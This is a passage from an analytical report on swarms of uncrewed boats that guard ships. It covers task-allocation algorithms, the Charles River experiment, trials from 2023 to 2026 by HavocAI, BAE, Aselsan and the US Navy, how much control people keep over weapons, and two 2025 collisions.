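Distance is a poor measure against a fast attacker. The formula would favour a guard boat 50 metres behind a 40-knot attack boat over one 90 metres ahead, although only the boat ahead has a chance of intercepting it. The time each boat needs to reach the attacker would be a better measure, and the equations would work in the same way. The software in the capture-the-flag game already partly accounted for this by also using the difference in heading to assign defenders to intruders, and by aiming defenders at points ahead of the intruder.

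### From a task to a heading and a speed

Once a boat has a task, it still has to reconcile several aims. A patrolling boat should spread out from its neighbours, search its own patch of water and avoid collisions, and these may call for different headings. Interval programming, which Michael Benjamin of MIT introduced in 2004, handles this by having each aim score every possible combination of heading and speed. The software then picks the combination with the highest weighted total:

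(h*, v*) = the pair (h, v) that maximises Σₙ aₙwₙfₙ(h, v)

- h is a heading and v a speed, each from a fixed list of possible values. h* and v* are the ones the boat adopts.
- fₙ(h, v) is the score that behaviour n gives to that heading and speed.
- wₙ is the weight of behaviour n.
- aₙ is 1 if the boat's current task uses behaviour n and 0 if it does not.

The last symbol connects the two layers. When a boat's strongest opinion changes from patrol to intercept, the patrol behaviours switch off and Trail switches on. A patrolling boat has one behaviour that favours headings towards the centre of its cell, the area of water closer to it than to any other patrolling boat, and another that favours headings that search the cell. The solver repeats the calculation four times a second.

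Suppose an intruder is due east (090 degrees) of a guard boat, and another guard boat is in the way. Trail scores headings of 070, 090 and 110 at 90, 100 and 70. Collision avoidance scores them at 60, 0 and 90. With equal weights, the totals are 150, 100 and 160, so the boat steers 110 and passes to the right of the other guard boat. If Trail has double weight, the totals are 240, 200 and 230, so the boat steers 070 and passes to the left.

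Averaging the two good headings would have produced 090, straight at the other boat. Many simpler methods need scores with a single peak, but interval programming can handle two good choices with a bad one between them. Its solver requires only that each score consist of straight-line pieces. However, a small change in the weights can switch which side the boat passes on.

### What happened on the river

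The researchers used two intruders. One was a USV on a fixed route that repeatedly entered the patrol area. A human operator drove the other and could head for the protected vessel at any time, which made the test harder than one with only scripted attackers. Both intruders were often in the area at once.

Paine and colleagues recorded each guard boat's distance from the intruder at five intrusions. The table lists the two nearest boats at each intrusion and the inputs that the formula above produces for them.

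| Intrusion | Nearest boat | Second nearest | Guard boats within 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oak, 54.7 m (input 0.60) | Ben, 81.9 m (0.24) | 4 of 7 |
| 2 | Oak, 24.3 m (1.00) | Abe, 26.3 m (0.98) | 4 of 7 |
| 3 | Pip, 23.3 m (1.00) | Max, 43.0 m (0.76) | 6 of 7 |
| 4 | Pip, 80.7 m (0.26) | Cal, 84.9 m (0.20) | 3 of 7 |
| 5 | Pip, 47.4 m (0.70) | Ben, 51.0 m (0.65) | 6 of 7 |

In all five cases, the boats with the shortest distances went to intercept, as a central computer with all the distances would have chosen. This is a meaningful result for boats that exchange only a few numbers a second. But there were only five intrusions, and success was measured by the same distance that the designers built into the boats' inputs. The paper does not report how quickly the boats reached the intruders, or whether any intruder reached the protected vessel first.

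On average, the boats divided the work by battery charge as intended, with those with more charge patrolling and those with less loitering. This division lapsed for 5 to 38 seconds at a time, mostly while boats were changing places, because the two zones were about 20 metres apart and the boats travelled at about a metre per second. The longer lapses happened around the time of intrusions and during an emergency between 23 and 25 minutes into the mission, when the whole group had to move towards the dock to avoid other river traffic.

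The other weakness was computing time. Each nearby vessel adds a collision-avoidance behaviour for the solver to weigh, and with six or more of them the average calculation took longer than the quarter of a second allowed. This happened only at launch and recovery, when all the boats were within 25 metres of one another. The researchers regard it as untypical, and on a patrol it is. But the Navy's boats closed in around an intruder in 2014, and if boats running this software did the same, their steering calculations might slow down just when they were closest together. A faster computer would probably solve the problem.

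The researchers recorded no significant communication problems, and nobody tried to jam the radios. In an earlier two-hour mission on the same river, eight boats searched for simulated patches of water to sample. One boat failed and later rejoined, while the others carried on without help from the operators.

The benefit of exchanging opinions is less certain. In simulated games of capture the flag, the researchers played their team against a version of it with the exchange switched off. The full version won 50.6 per cent of the games, tied 11.7 per cent and lost 37.7 per cent. They concluded that most of the team's advantage over other opponents came from the behaviours of the individual boats, and suggested that the exchange might matter more in larger teams. They did not run this comparison for the guard mission.

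### Three boats, one intruder and a lost message

A simplified calculation shows what the messages do. Three guard boats, A, B and C, could reach an intruder in 40, 70 and 85 seconds. The interception formula, with seconds in place of metres, gives them inputs of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. Each boat sends its input to the other two, subtracts the inputs it receives from its own, and goes if the result is positive. This is one round of the census with an influence of −1 between boats. It leaves out the resistance, the levelling-off and the other tasks.

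Boat A, which can get there first, gets 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 and goes. Boat B gets 0.4 − 0.8 − 0.2 = −0.6 and boat C gets 0.2 − 0.8 − 0.4 = −1.0, so both stay.

Suppose A's first message fails to reach B. B still has A's input from before the alarm, which was zero, so it gets 0.4 − 0 − 0.2 = 0.2 and heads for the same intruder as A.

The opposite error, in which no boat responds, can also occur. If a supervisor recalls A while it is on its way, A's input drops to zero. If the message announcing this does not reach B, B keeps subtracting A's old input of 0.8 and stays where it is. C receives the message, but it gets 0.2 − 0 − 0.4 = −0.2, so it also stays, leaving the intruder to B.

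| Boat | Time to intruder | All messages arrive | A's first message to B is lost | A is recalled and B does not hear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 s | 0.2, goes | 0.2, goes | Recalled |
| B | 70 s | −0.6, stays | 0.2, goes | −0.6, stays |
| C | 85 s | −1.0, stays | −1.0, stays | −0.2, stays |

In this example, A's next message corrects either mistake a second later. The full method may recover less easily from mistakes, because the boats send opinions that influence one another and several divisions of the work are stable. An early error could therefore lead the boats to settle on a different division.

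In the experiment, a boat ignored any neighbour it had not heard from for two seconds. If the silence lasted that long in the first case, B would leave A out and keep going. In the second, B would drop A's old value, get 0.2 and go. Longer silences between guard boats therefore tend to make too many boats respond. If all the links between the three boats failed, each would use only its own input and all three would chase the same intruder, leaving the other sides of the ship open.

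Guard boats need the protected ship's broadcast to learn an intruder's position, so jamming strong enough to block it could leave the ship with no response at all. Two seconds also matters more at higher speeds, because the test boats moved about two metres in that time, whereas a 40-knot attack boat covers 41.

### Two other ways to plan a defence

The boats on the Charles River reacted to the intruders' positions without modelling their aims. Yuwen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained coalition games for USV swarm confrontation*, model the other side as a player with its own aims. Two swarms, red and blue, each send some boats towards the enemy's command centre and keep others back to defend. Each defender tries to close on its assigned intruder, stay midway between that intruder and the command centre, and keep formation, among other aims. Every departure from an aim adds to a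 boat's penalty, and each swarm tries to minimise the average penalty across its boats.

The boats' software then looks for a Nash equilibrium, an arrangement in which neither swarm could do better by moving only its own boats. Yuwen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, exactly one such arrangement exists and the boats will approach it despite waves and uncertainty about how each hull responds. They illustrate the method with a simulation of six boats on each side.

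The method relies on conditions that would be hard to meet in a real fight. The designer must decide beforehand which defender takes which intruder. The proof assumes that all the boats on both sides estimate one another's positions through a shared communication network, which an enemy would be unlikely to join. It also requires attackers to put much more weight on reaching their target than on avoiding the other side's boats. An attacker in the model tries to avoid every boat in the opposing swarm, including that swarm's own attackers, so against a swarm of six the weight on reaching the target must be more than about six times the weight on avoidance. That may suit a one-way attack boat, but the proof might not cover a cautious raider. Finally, the boats are guaranteed to respect limits such as the edge of the operating area only once they reach the equilibrium, and they may break those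 limits on the way.

An older approach plans the defenders' routes in advance. Walton, Kaminer and colleagues (2021), in *Defense Against Adversarial Swarms with Parameter Uncertainty*, simulated 10 defenders protecting a high-value unit from 100 attackers. Both sides could destroy each other's vehicles, with a probability that depended on how close they were. The computer looked for the defenders' routes that minimised the chance of losing the protected unit:

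J = ∫ [1 − P₀(T, θ)] φ(θ) dθ

Here P₀(T, θ) is the probability that the unit survives until the final time T, and θ is something the defenders do not know about the attackers, such as the range of their weapons. The function φ(θ) gives the likelihood of each possible value of θ. The integral adds up the risk over all these values, so the plan has to work reasonably well against different kinds of attackers.

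When the researchers optimised the routes for one assumed set of attackers, small changes in some of the assumptions made the defence fail catastrophically. This happened, for example, when the attackers were less inclined to keep away from the defenders than the plan had assumed. Plans made for a range of values held up much better against several of these changes, but brought little or no improvement for two of the unknowns in one model. Walton and colleagues varied only one unknown at a time, while a real defender would be unsure about many things at once.

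The lesson of the 2021 simulation also applies to the later methods, because their designers also choose numbers in advance, such as the 25- and 100-metre limits used on the Charles River. Those limits suited boats moving at walking pace. An attacker at 40 knots would cover 100 metres in under five seconds, so a navy would have to choose much larger values and test how badly the group performs when those values are wrong.

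### What a supervisor can and cannot predict

A supervisor who knows the rules can predict the Charles River group's general behaviour quite well. Boats with more charge will usually patrol, the closest boats will go to an intruder, and a boat more than 100 metres away will have no reason of its own to join them. The boats already broadcast their opinions as numbers, so a screen could also show which boat is leaning towards a new task before it turns. That might reduce the distrust that observers of the Navy's target boats felt after sudden manoeuvres. Paine and colleagues did not test such a display.

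Individual choices are harder to predict. At the second intrusion Oak was only two metres closer than Abe, and at the fifth Pip was less than four metres closer than Ben, so a small position error or a late message could have reversed the order. The supervisor also can't look up the number of responders in a setting, because there is no quota. Predicting which side a boat will pass on would require knowing all the weights. If the link to the supervisor fails, the boats can keep dividing the work, but the supervisor can no longer see how they do it.

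These uncertainties may be acceptable for a guard force, because it often matters little whether Oak or Abe goes to look. None of the three methods addresses the much more important question of whether the boat they are going to look at is an enemy. The coalition game labels every boat red or blue from the start, and the 2021 simulation defines all 100 attackers as hostile. On the Charles River, a boat became an intruder when the protected vessel broadcast its position as a target. The river traffic that forced the group towards the dock was not part of the test, and the boats' equations included no way to determine whether it was dangerous.

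## Trials of escort and live fire from 2023 to 2026

In Paine and colleagues' experiment on the Charles River in Massachusetts, the guard boats trailed intruders but did not try to block or fire at them. Between 2023 and 2026, companies and armed forces tested boats that escort a ship, fire a machine gun or carry a warhead into a target. The trials differed in which decisions they left to people. Nearly all the evidence comes from the companies that sell the boats and the forces that ran the exercises.

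### HavocAI's escort of an Army vessel

The American company HavocAI builds the Rampage, a 14-foot electric USV. In an interview for *HavocAI USVs With SAIC Routers Escort Army Ship in Exercises* (Burgess, 2026), the company's chief executive, Paul Lwin, said that six Rampages had escorted a US Army support vessel in the Pacific and had responded by themselves to an approaching vessel. He also showed a video of a similar, earlier demonstration.

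The more detailed description seems to come from the video. Six boats surround the support vessel. A "threat vessel" approaches from ahead and to the left, and the nearest guard boat leaves the formation to meet it. When the threat vessel turns away, the escorts re-form around the support vessel and the nearest boat chases the threat vessel as a "kamikaze", or one-way attack boat.

Lwin said that the boats picked up the vessel with their sensors and data links and worked out "with no humans in the loop" how to go on protecting the ship. That description covers steering, keeping formation and choosing which boat responds, but Lwin did not explain how the boats knew that the vessel was hostile. Software that treated everything approaching as a threat would make no mistakes in a demonstration with only one approaching vessel, but near a busy port it would send boats after ferries and fishermen.

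The claim does not cover a real attack either. Burgess mentions no warhead, collision or damage to the other vessel, so the guard boat was almost certainly simulating an attack. In June 2025 Lwin told Defense One (2025) that the challenge was to develop the autonomous behaviours that would make HavocAI's 42-foot boats a weapon. The company was also still working out, with larger defence contractors, how to launch existing missiles from a planned 100-foot vessel. It may have made progress since then, but the video of the chase is not evidence that it has.

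A person also has to start the boats. *Meet The Former Burmese Refugee* (2026), a profile of Lwin, describes him drawing a box around boat icons on a laptop, choosing a few parameters and clicking "Start Play". Seconds later, Rampages a mile away start to move. In a press release, Havoc (2026) says its software lets a single operator "supervise and direct" large teams of vehicles. The operator is therefore in the loop for starting a mission and perhaps on the loop afterwards. If an armed version then chased and struck a vessel on its own, the last human approval would be the click that started the mission, given before the target appeared.

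The chase itself is questionable, because a guard boat is supposed to make vessels turn away, and a retreating vessel has already done so. It may be an attacker coming round for another run, or its skipper may have heeded the warning, so the case for destroying it is weaker than before it turned. The Rampage also has a top speed of only 15 knots, so it could not catch the fast attack boats of the Gulf and the Red Sea, but it could catch many fishing boats.

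HavocAI's claim about ease of use is better supported. Lwin said that soldiers needed two days of training to launch the boats and operate the software. The boats' radar and cameras tracked nearby vessels, and a router from the contractor SAIC sent the tracks to command centres over two military data networks, Link 11 and Link 16, so commanders could see what the guard boats had found. Burgess does not report how many times the boats practised the escort, or whether they ever missed a vessel or chased the wrong one.

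### Watching and reporting in Casiguran Sound

In June 2026, American soldiers used a swarm of USVs to screen an Army Logistics Support Vessel as it approached the Philippine port of Casiguran during Salaknib, an exercise of the American and Philippine armies. Warren (2026) gives the official account in *Salaknib 2026*. The ship carried Philippine troops and vehicles, including armoured personnel carriers, more than 260 miles, and the boats escorted it for about the last six. They spread out across a wide perimeter, steered themselves, watched for "potential threats or anomalies" and sent what they found to people ashore.

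HavocAI probably built these boats too, since Military Times noticed the name HAVOC on one in the Army's photographs. According to a caption in the U.S. Army's *Army demonstrates security capabilities with autonomous maritime systems at Salaknib 26*, soldiers recovered a boat at Casiguran on 9 June. But Lwin described a different escort, involving another type of support vessel, and the similar demonstration that Burgess mentions took place at Balikatan, a larger exercise held earlier in the year. The two exercises are easy to confuse because the same battalion took part in both. *U.S. Soldiers prepare and launch an Unmanned Surface Vessel in the Philippines* (Hall, 2026) shows the battalion's soldiers launching a boat for coastal surveillance in Laoag on 29 April, during Balikatan. Nobody has reported a chase or a mock attack in Casiguran Sound.

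The boats in this exercise detected and reported, and people ashore would have decided what to do next. Warren does not mention an intruder, so they may have had nothing to decide. The exercise is evidence that soldiers can put a ring of sensors around a ship and receive the results, but it provides little evidence about whether the ring would catch an attacker.

Ben Outlaw, an industry representative at the exercise, made the much larger claim that the boats had the "ability to find, fix, target, kill, and confirm" and had cut a commander's decision-making "from hours to seconds". Private Caleb Hannah, who worked with them, called them intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance boats. Hannah's description fits the event better, because Warren describes no weapon or target. The time saved probably refers to how quickly information arrives, because a commander who learns of a boat within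 seconds still needs time to judge what it is doing.

### BAE's machine gun

BAE Systems, a British arms manufacturer, installed its control system, Nautomate, on a P38 fast boat and tested it in two scenarios. The P38, built by Der'a of Oman, is 14 metres long, can reach 60 knots and normally has a crew. In one scenario, the boat patrolled an area, identified a simulated threat vessel by itself and pursued it. In the other, it fired live ammunition from a machine gun on a remotely operated mount at a target about 1 kilometre away. Bahtic (2026) reported the trial in November 2026 in *BAE Systems tests autonomous weapon control on retrofitted fast boat*.

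The coxswain had to identify the target as a threat and give permission before the weapon station could fire, according to the project lead at BAE Systems. The station could then "fire at will", but only on that target, with software controlling the aim and timing of the shots. BAE does not say whether the coxswain was aboard or at a console elsewhere, so it is unclear whether the approval depended on a radio link.

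In an earlier press release about an autonomous inflatable boat, BAE Systems (2019) promised that the weapon would remain "firmly under a human operator's control" and that an operator would always make the final decision on engagement and targeting. The P38 trial was consistent with the promise about final decisions, and with the US Navy's 2014 rule that a sailor must initiate any fire. It is harder to reconcile with the promise of firm control, because permission to fire at will covers a whole engagement rather than a single burst.

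During an engagement, the target may stop, or the people on it may raise their hands. Limiting the gun to one target keeps it from switching targets, but another vessel can still cross the line of fire. In its account, BAE does not explain whether the permission expires or how quickly the coxswain can withdraw it.

The company also compared the software with a highly trained former Royal Marine who operated the weapon station manually. It says the autonomous system hit the target from about 1 kilometre, while the gunner had to get within about 500 metres before making direct hits. The software reportedly also used much less ammunition, at speed and in rough water, and the team repeated the live firing on a second day. The result is plausible, since a computer can correct for a boat's motion faster than a gunner can. But these are the company's own figures from a comparison with only one gunner,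 and they don't include the number of rounds and hits, the size and speed of the target, or the state of the sea.

If the advantage is real, it gives a supervisor more time. An attacker heading straight for a stationary guard boat at 40 knots takes about 24 seconds to get from 1 kilometre to 500 metres, and the supervisor could use those seconds to shoot, or to wait and look again. But a coxswain who wants to use the full range has to decide while the other boat is still more than a kilometre away, when it is harder to see who is aboard. The trial tested aim but not this judgement, because everyone involved knew what the target was.

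American forces have also fired weapons from USVs. On 23 October 2023, USVs working with crewed ships to identify targets fired lethal munitions in the Middle East for the first time, according to U.S. Naval Forces Central Command's *Exercise Digital Talon Advances Unmanned Lethality at Sea* (2023). In 2026, a Saildrone Surveyor, a large uncrewed boat, launched two missiles off Hawaii during the multinational exercise RIMPAC. ExecutiveBiz's *Lockheed Martin, Saildrone Demonstrate USV Missile Launch* (2026) describes a launch against data for a stand-in high-speed craft, the kind of target a guard boat would face, but does not mention a hit. The boat sailed itself, while people decided to fire and operated the fire-control system remotely, according to TechRadar's *Lockheed carries out missile launches directly from a drone boat*. The article gives the missile an effective range of 18 kilometres,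 a distance at which the person approving the launch would depend entirely on sensor data.

### Turkey's Albatros-S

The Turkish defence company Aselsan tested a swarm that attacks by collision. Naval News' *SINKEX* describes the test, which took place off Mersin in the eastern Mediterranean on 8 October 2023. A Bayraktar TB2, a remotely piloted aircraft, found a 22-metre target ship. A control station then sent eight Albatros-S boats towards it. One boat, carrying a live warhead, hit the ship and sank it within minutes.

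The Albatros-S is 7.2 metres long, can exceed 40 knots and carries at least 250 kilograms. Naval News says the boats can navigate and carry out tasks in formation without central control, and can continue if some drop out. Aselsan had already demonstrated the swarm technology with four boats and then with eight in 2022. In the 2023 test, the TB2 aircraft, rather than the swarm, determined the target, according to the Turkish defence ministry, as quoted in Overt Defense's *Turkey Demonstrates Swarm Attack Capabilities of ALBATROS-S Kamikaze USVs* (2023). People on the ground operate the TB2, so one of them probably picked out the ship on a screen.

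The swarm probably did not choose which boat would strike either, because Aselsan had fitted only one with a warhead. The accounts do not describe what the other seven did during the final run, or mention the target moving or shooting back. Eight boats approached together but only one attacked, though Daily Sabah repeats the ministry's claim that this was the world's first swarm attack by uncrewed boats working with an uncrewed aircraft.

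Although this was an attack on a ship rather than an escort, it is relevant to guard boats because it involved a physical impact, which the HavocAI chase did not. It also shows one role a person can have when the boat itself is the weapon. Someone at the control station committed the swarm to a particular ship, but it is unclear from the reports whether anyone had to approve the last part of the run or could have called it off.

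### Approving a shot and committing a boat

A supervisor has almost no time to cancel a shot after approving it, because a bullet from a heavy machine gun can't be recalled and covers a kilometre in less than two seconds. But the supervisor can withhold the next burst, and firing doesn't use up the guard boat.

A supervisor has much longer to call off a one-way attack boat. A 40-knot boat takes 90 seconds to cover a nautical mile, and the supervisor could still turn it aside for most of that time. If the supervisor takes five seconds to notice a mistake and react, the order takes one second to arrive and the boat needs three seconds to steer clear, the last chance to call off the attack comes nine seconds before impact. The boat's distance from its target at that moment depends on how fast the two are closing.

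| Attack boat | Target | Distance at the last chance to recall |
|---|---|---|
| 15 knots, as fast as a Rampage | Stationary | 70 m |
| 40 knots, as fast as an Albatros-S | Stationary | 185 m |
| 15 knots | Coming head-on at 40 knots | 255 m |
| 40 knots | Coming head-on at 40 knots | 370 m |

A one-way attack boat gives its supervisor more time to reconsider, over a minute if it is sent from a mile away. That time helps only if the boat can receive and obey a recall. Naval News reports that a later version, the Albatros Kamikaze, will have a jam-resistant radio and a satellite link, which could carry a recall order, but does not say that the boat would accept one. BAE Systems' brochure *Nautomate®* lists an emergency stop for the operator and a procedure for lost communications among the control system's safety features, but does not specify whether the emergency stop also stops a gun from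 firing.

The more important difference is what happens if the supervisor does nothing or loses the link. A gun that needs approval for each burst will not fire, but a one-way attack boat already on its way will hit its target unless somebody intervenes, because the supervisor is only on the loop after launch. BAE's arrangement falls between the two, because the gun needs permission to start firing but may then continue.

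| Arrangement | What the person approves | If the person then does nothing | When it becomes irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun, with approval for each burst | One burst | The gun stops after that burst | When the burst is on its way |
| BAE's weapon station | Fire on one target | The gun may keep firing at that target | Burst by burst |
| One-way attack boat, approved when it leaves | An attack on one target | The boat hits the target | When it is too close to turn aside |
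| One-way attack boat, approved again near the target | Pursuit, then impact | The boat follows but does not strike | Seconds after the second approval |

Guns also allow a supervisor to use less force. A guard boat with a gun can fire a warning burst ahead of a suspicious craft or aim at its engine. A boat armed only with a warhead can block or follow the craft, but it can attack only by destroying itself along with the target. A ship guarded by six such boats could lose them all to six cheap decoys.

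A recalled boat would need a reliable way to make its warhead safe, because it returns with explosives aboard and has to rejoin a formation around a crewed ship. According to Military Times, the Army's photographs from Casiguran appear to show soldiers wading into chest-deep water to recover a boat by hand, which would be dangerous with a live warhead aboard.

The arrangement in the table's last row would return the most important decision, whether to strike, to the supervisor. The boat would leave without waiting, stay near the suspicious craft and strike only after a second approval. None of the published accounts describes a test of this. It would suit an encounter with a slow craft, or one that hesitates when a guard boat blocks its path. It would be much harder against a 40-knot attacker, because a 15-knot Rampage could not keep up. Even with a 40-knot guard boat, the two would meet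 in 45 seconds if they started a mile apart and headed towards each other, and the supervisor would have to give both approvals within that time.

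## The US Navy's small uncrewed boats since 2024

HavocAI, BAE Systems and Aselsan tested between one and eight boats at a time, while the US Navy bought small USVs by the hundred over the same period. Captain Garrett Miller, who commands the group that prepares them for the fleet, said the Navy went from four to hundreds within 2025 (Fletcher, *US Navy to deploy unmanned systems with surface forces this year*, 2026).

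Most of these boats seem to be Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARCs), 16-foot USVs built by BlackSea Technologies of Baltimore. Defense One's *Crowded field of robot-boat makers vies for Navy's attention* (2026) puts the number bought at several hundred. In August 2025 Reuters reported, citing procurement records, that the Navy had committed at least $160 million to BlackSea, which was building dozens of GARCs a month. At two dozen a month, BlackSea would build 288 in a year, so Miller's claim is plausible. He did not give an exact figure or say how many of the boats were ready for use.

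### The GARC and its squadrons

A GARC can carry up to 1,000 pounds and travel 700 nautical miles at 22 knots, according to BlackSea's figures in Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026). Operators can steer it by hand, give it a target to follow by radar, or control several boats as a swarm.

These figures suit surveillance better than escort. At 22 knots the fuel lasts about 32 hours, so a GARC could not cross an ocean with a transport unless somebody refuelled it or hoisted it aboard. It would also be slow to catch up after inspecting a contact. If it ended up a mile behind a ship steaming at 20 knots, it would need half an hour at 22 knots to rejoin. Its top speed may be higher, but running faster would shorten its range.

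The Navy got its first GARCs through a Pentagon fund for small companies new to defence work, and used them to test different equipment. In July 2024 it awarded a production contract for a version with longer range and better reliability, according to the U.S. Navy's *Small Unmanned Surface Vehicles (sUSV) Family of Systems (FoS)* (2025). In March 2025 it launched several GARCs from ships under way, as a ship far from port would have to launch its guard boats.

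*Meet the Navy's newest sea drone squadron* (Ziezulewicz, 2024) introduced Unmanned Surface Vessel Squadron 3 in May 2024. By June 2025 the Navy had given small USVs to Squadron 3 and Squadron 7 "for testing and experimentation" (U.S. Navy, *Acting Chief of Naval Operations Adm. Jim Kilby Visits BlackSea Technologies*, 2025). The Navy added three divisions to Squadron 3 on 22 January 2026. It also created an enlisted specialism, the robotics warfare specialist, for the sailors who operate the boats.

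Admiral Daryl Caudle, the chief of naval operations, worried that the Navy was getting the boats faster than it could set up units to run them. He told reporters in January 2026 that the Pentagon gets up to speed "very quickly on buying things", but that the Navy then has to work out how to use and maintain them. Without the right units, he said, the Navy could not train with the boats, and commanders would not know what to ask for.

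Official accounts differ on how far this work has progressed. Rebecca Gassler, who is in charge of buying robotic and autonomous systems for the Navy, told senators in April 2026 that "we are no longer experimenting" with them (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels*, 2026). Three months later, an official release still listed the GARC among "experimental systems" (EIN Presswire, *USVDIV-32 conducts a live-fire exercise at RIMPAC 2026*, 2026).

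### The follow-on boat

The Navy is buying a second type of small USV, called sUSV Next, to complement the GARC. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that adapts commercial technology for military use, chose a prototype in July 2024 and declared it a success that November. The Navy approved production in January 2025 and awarded a large contract in May. The Navy's fact file does not include the builder's name or the number of boats.

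The prototype's software was supposed to let several boats cooperate. But the two assessments that the Navy lists before it approved production covered the boat's behaviour in waves and "single-agent autonomy", meaning one boat at a time. The Defense Innovation Unit bought eight more prototypes for a separate project on controlling mixed groups of vessels. On the public evidence, the Navy approved production without testing how the boats behave near one another, which is the hard part for a guard force.

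### Are the boats meant to guard ships?

The follow-on programme seems to have begun with a role close to guard duty. A notice to industry, quoted by Defense Daily, requested small USV "interceptors" and software for intercepting together. However, an interceptor may simply be a boat that finds and rams an enemy vessel. Gassler told the senators that the original small USVs were mostly for one-way attack, and that the Navy had since revised its strategy to give them more varied payloads.

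She gave two lists of missions for the Navy's uncrewed systems as a whole. The list of missions the Navy has designed them to do included "screening", the naval term for placing vessels around a force to protect it. The list of missions the Navy is now fielding them for included surveillance, communications, one-way attack and defence against aircraft, but not screening or escort.

The clearest claim that GARCs can guard ships comes from Lieutenant Sarah Weinstein, the commander of Division 32, which operates them. She told The Wall Street Journal in June 2026 that the GARC was designed for a limited set of tasks and "we've turned it into something that can do escort". She did not describe an escort trial, so it is unclear whether the boats had kept station around a moving ship or dealt with an intruder.

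Senator Tim Kaine, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, said that when senators asked how the Navy protected ships and other naval assets from threats on or under the water, "the answers were not as fleshed out" as those about threats from the air. Gassler confirmed that countering hostile USVs was part of her job, but said her office was still working on the top-level requirements. The Navy had therefore bought hundreds of small boats before deciding what it needed to stop an enemy's boats. Guarding ships is best described as a role that the squadrons have added to the boats' original purpose.

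In their best-documented exercises, the GARCs were the attackers. Weinstein's division took them to Poland in 2026 to simulate a boat attack that allied crews could practise against during BALTOPS, a NATO exercise in the Baltic. On 17 July, off Hawaii, the division drove a GARC with an explosive warhead into the side of the former USS Peleliu, a retired amphibious assault ship. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time* (2026) reports that the strike left a substantial hole at the waterline and that a second GARC filmed the attack.

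This was the Navy's first live fire with a GARC, though another American force had used a larger boat, the Corsair, in combat several days earlier. After the launch at sea, operators ashore on Kauai took control of the boat, carried out the transit, identified the target and attacked it. The exercise is good evidence that a sailor can steer a GARC into a large, stationary ship from beyond the horizon. It did not test a swarm, or any software that chooses what to attack.

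### Eight boats under Leviathan

The Navy's main public evidence of GARC-sized boats working as a group is a demonstration of eight small USV prototypes. Defence Blog's *US Navy tests drone boat swarm* relays the announcement from the Navy office then buying the boats. The boats ran the four-component Leviathan Software Package.

- The Autonomy Baseline Library is the software that runs the boat without an operator at the controls. It follows a Navy standard for how such programs exchange data, so that companies can replace or add parts.
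- The Common Control System is the operators' side, for use in control stations ashore or aboard ship.
- The perception tools interpret what the boat's sensors pick up.
- Automatic Target Recognition assigns a type to what the sensors have found.

Leviathan covers more of a guard boat's work than CARACaS did in the Navy's 2014 trial, when a helicopter crew had to pick out the intruder. Target recognition is the most important component for any later use of weapons, but the announcement contains nothing about what the boats had to recognise or how often they were right.

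According to the Navy, the eight boats operated with "minimal human input", and the software allows one operator to manage several vessels. The Navy did not define "minimal human input", which could mean that one person gave the group a task and then watched, or that several people stepped in now and then. Even a little input per boat adds up. If each boat needs two minutes of attention three times an hour, eight boats will occupy one operator for 48 minutes of every hour, leaving 12 minutes for other work, such as studying a suspicious craft.

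The announcement gives no measurements, such as duration, distance, sea state, number of operators or number of interventions, and doesn't describe the task, so how well the boats ran is unknown. The demonstration does show that the Navy could get eight boats running on its own software, which is a step towards not depending on one supplier.

Some Pentagon officials were unimpressed. In April 2025 the same office posted on LinkedIn about a successful demonstration, probably this one, of the software that controls BlackSea's boats. Colin Carroll, then chief of staff to Deputy Secretary of Defense Steven Feinberg, replied publicly that he had "a feeling that there are changes in this program's future". Reuters reports that Feinberg later questioned Navy officials about whether some of their uncrewed boats were worth the cost. Reuters put the price of American boats at up to a few million dollars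 each, compared with about $250,000 for Ukraine's, which are mostly remote-controlled.

### Two accidents in the summer of 2025

The first accident happened at 3:28 p.m. on 23 June 2025, in Channel Islands Harbor in California. A support boat was towing a USV out of the harbour for a test when the USV's engine started. The USV accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. DefenseScoop first reported the accident in *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, which says the Navy asked the Coast Guard and the local harbour patrol for help. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention.

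A spokesperson for the Navy command responsible said that, according to a preliminary investigation, the USV had "received an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". The Navy command halted the activity to review safety and added new procedures. It did not answer DefenseScoop's question about whether a person or a technical fault had sent the engine command, and it would not confirm that the boat was a GARC. Four people familiar with the accident later told Reuters that BlackSea had built the boat.

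The second accident followed in July, during a Navy test off the California coast meant to show off the Pentagon's best autonomous boats. One boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software fault, another hit its starboard side, flew over its deck and landed in the water. Competitors BlackSea and Saronic had each built one of the boats. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes footage of a grey boat lying motionless as a black one approaches at high speed. Two sources verified the footage for Reuters, which also matched the number on one hull, GARC-096, to the type.

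The only public explanation of both accidents comes from one person with direct knowledge, who spoke to Reuters anonymously. This person blamed software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment. A Pentagon spokesperson said only that the Pentagon tested drones through a "competitive and iterative approach".

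Two other sources told Reuters that after the collision, the Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product. Nobody has publicly confirmed that the company's software was running on either boat involved, or that it was at fault.

If the anonymous account is right, the weak point was the connection between two computer systems. Such a boat has its builder's own controls for the engine and rudder, and a second program, often from another company, sends commands to those controls. Each system can work correctly by itself but still conflict with the other over which is in control or whether the engine should be running. This connection matters more because the Navy wants software it can swap between boats. A common standard such as Leviathan's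 should make such faults rarer in the long run, but every new pairing of boat and software still needs its own tests.

Bryan Clark, who studies autonomous warfare at the Hudson Institute, took the accidents as a sign that the Navy would have to adapt its tactics as it learned what the boats could do. That is a fair reading, since tests are the right place for new boats to fail, but the Navy had signed production contracts for both types of small USV before either accident.

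### What auditors and Congress have asked

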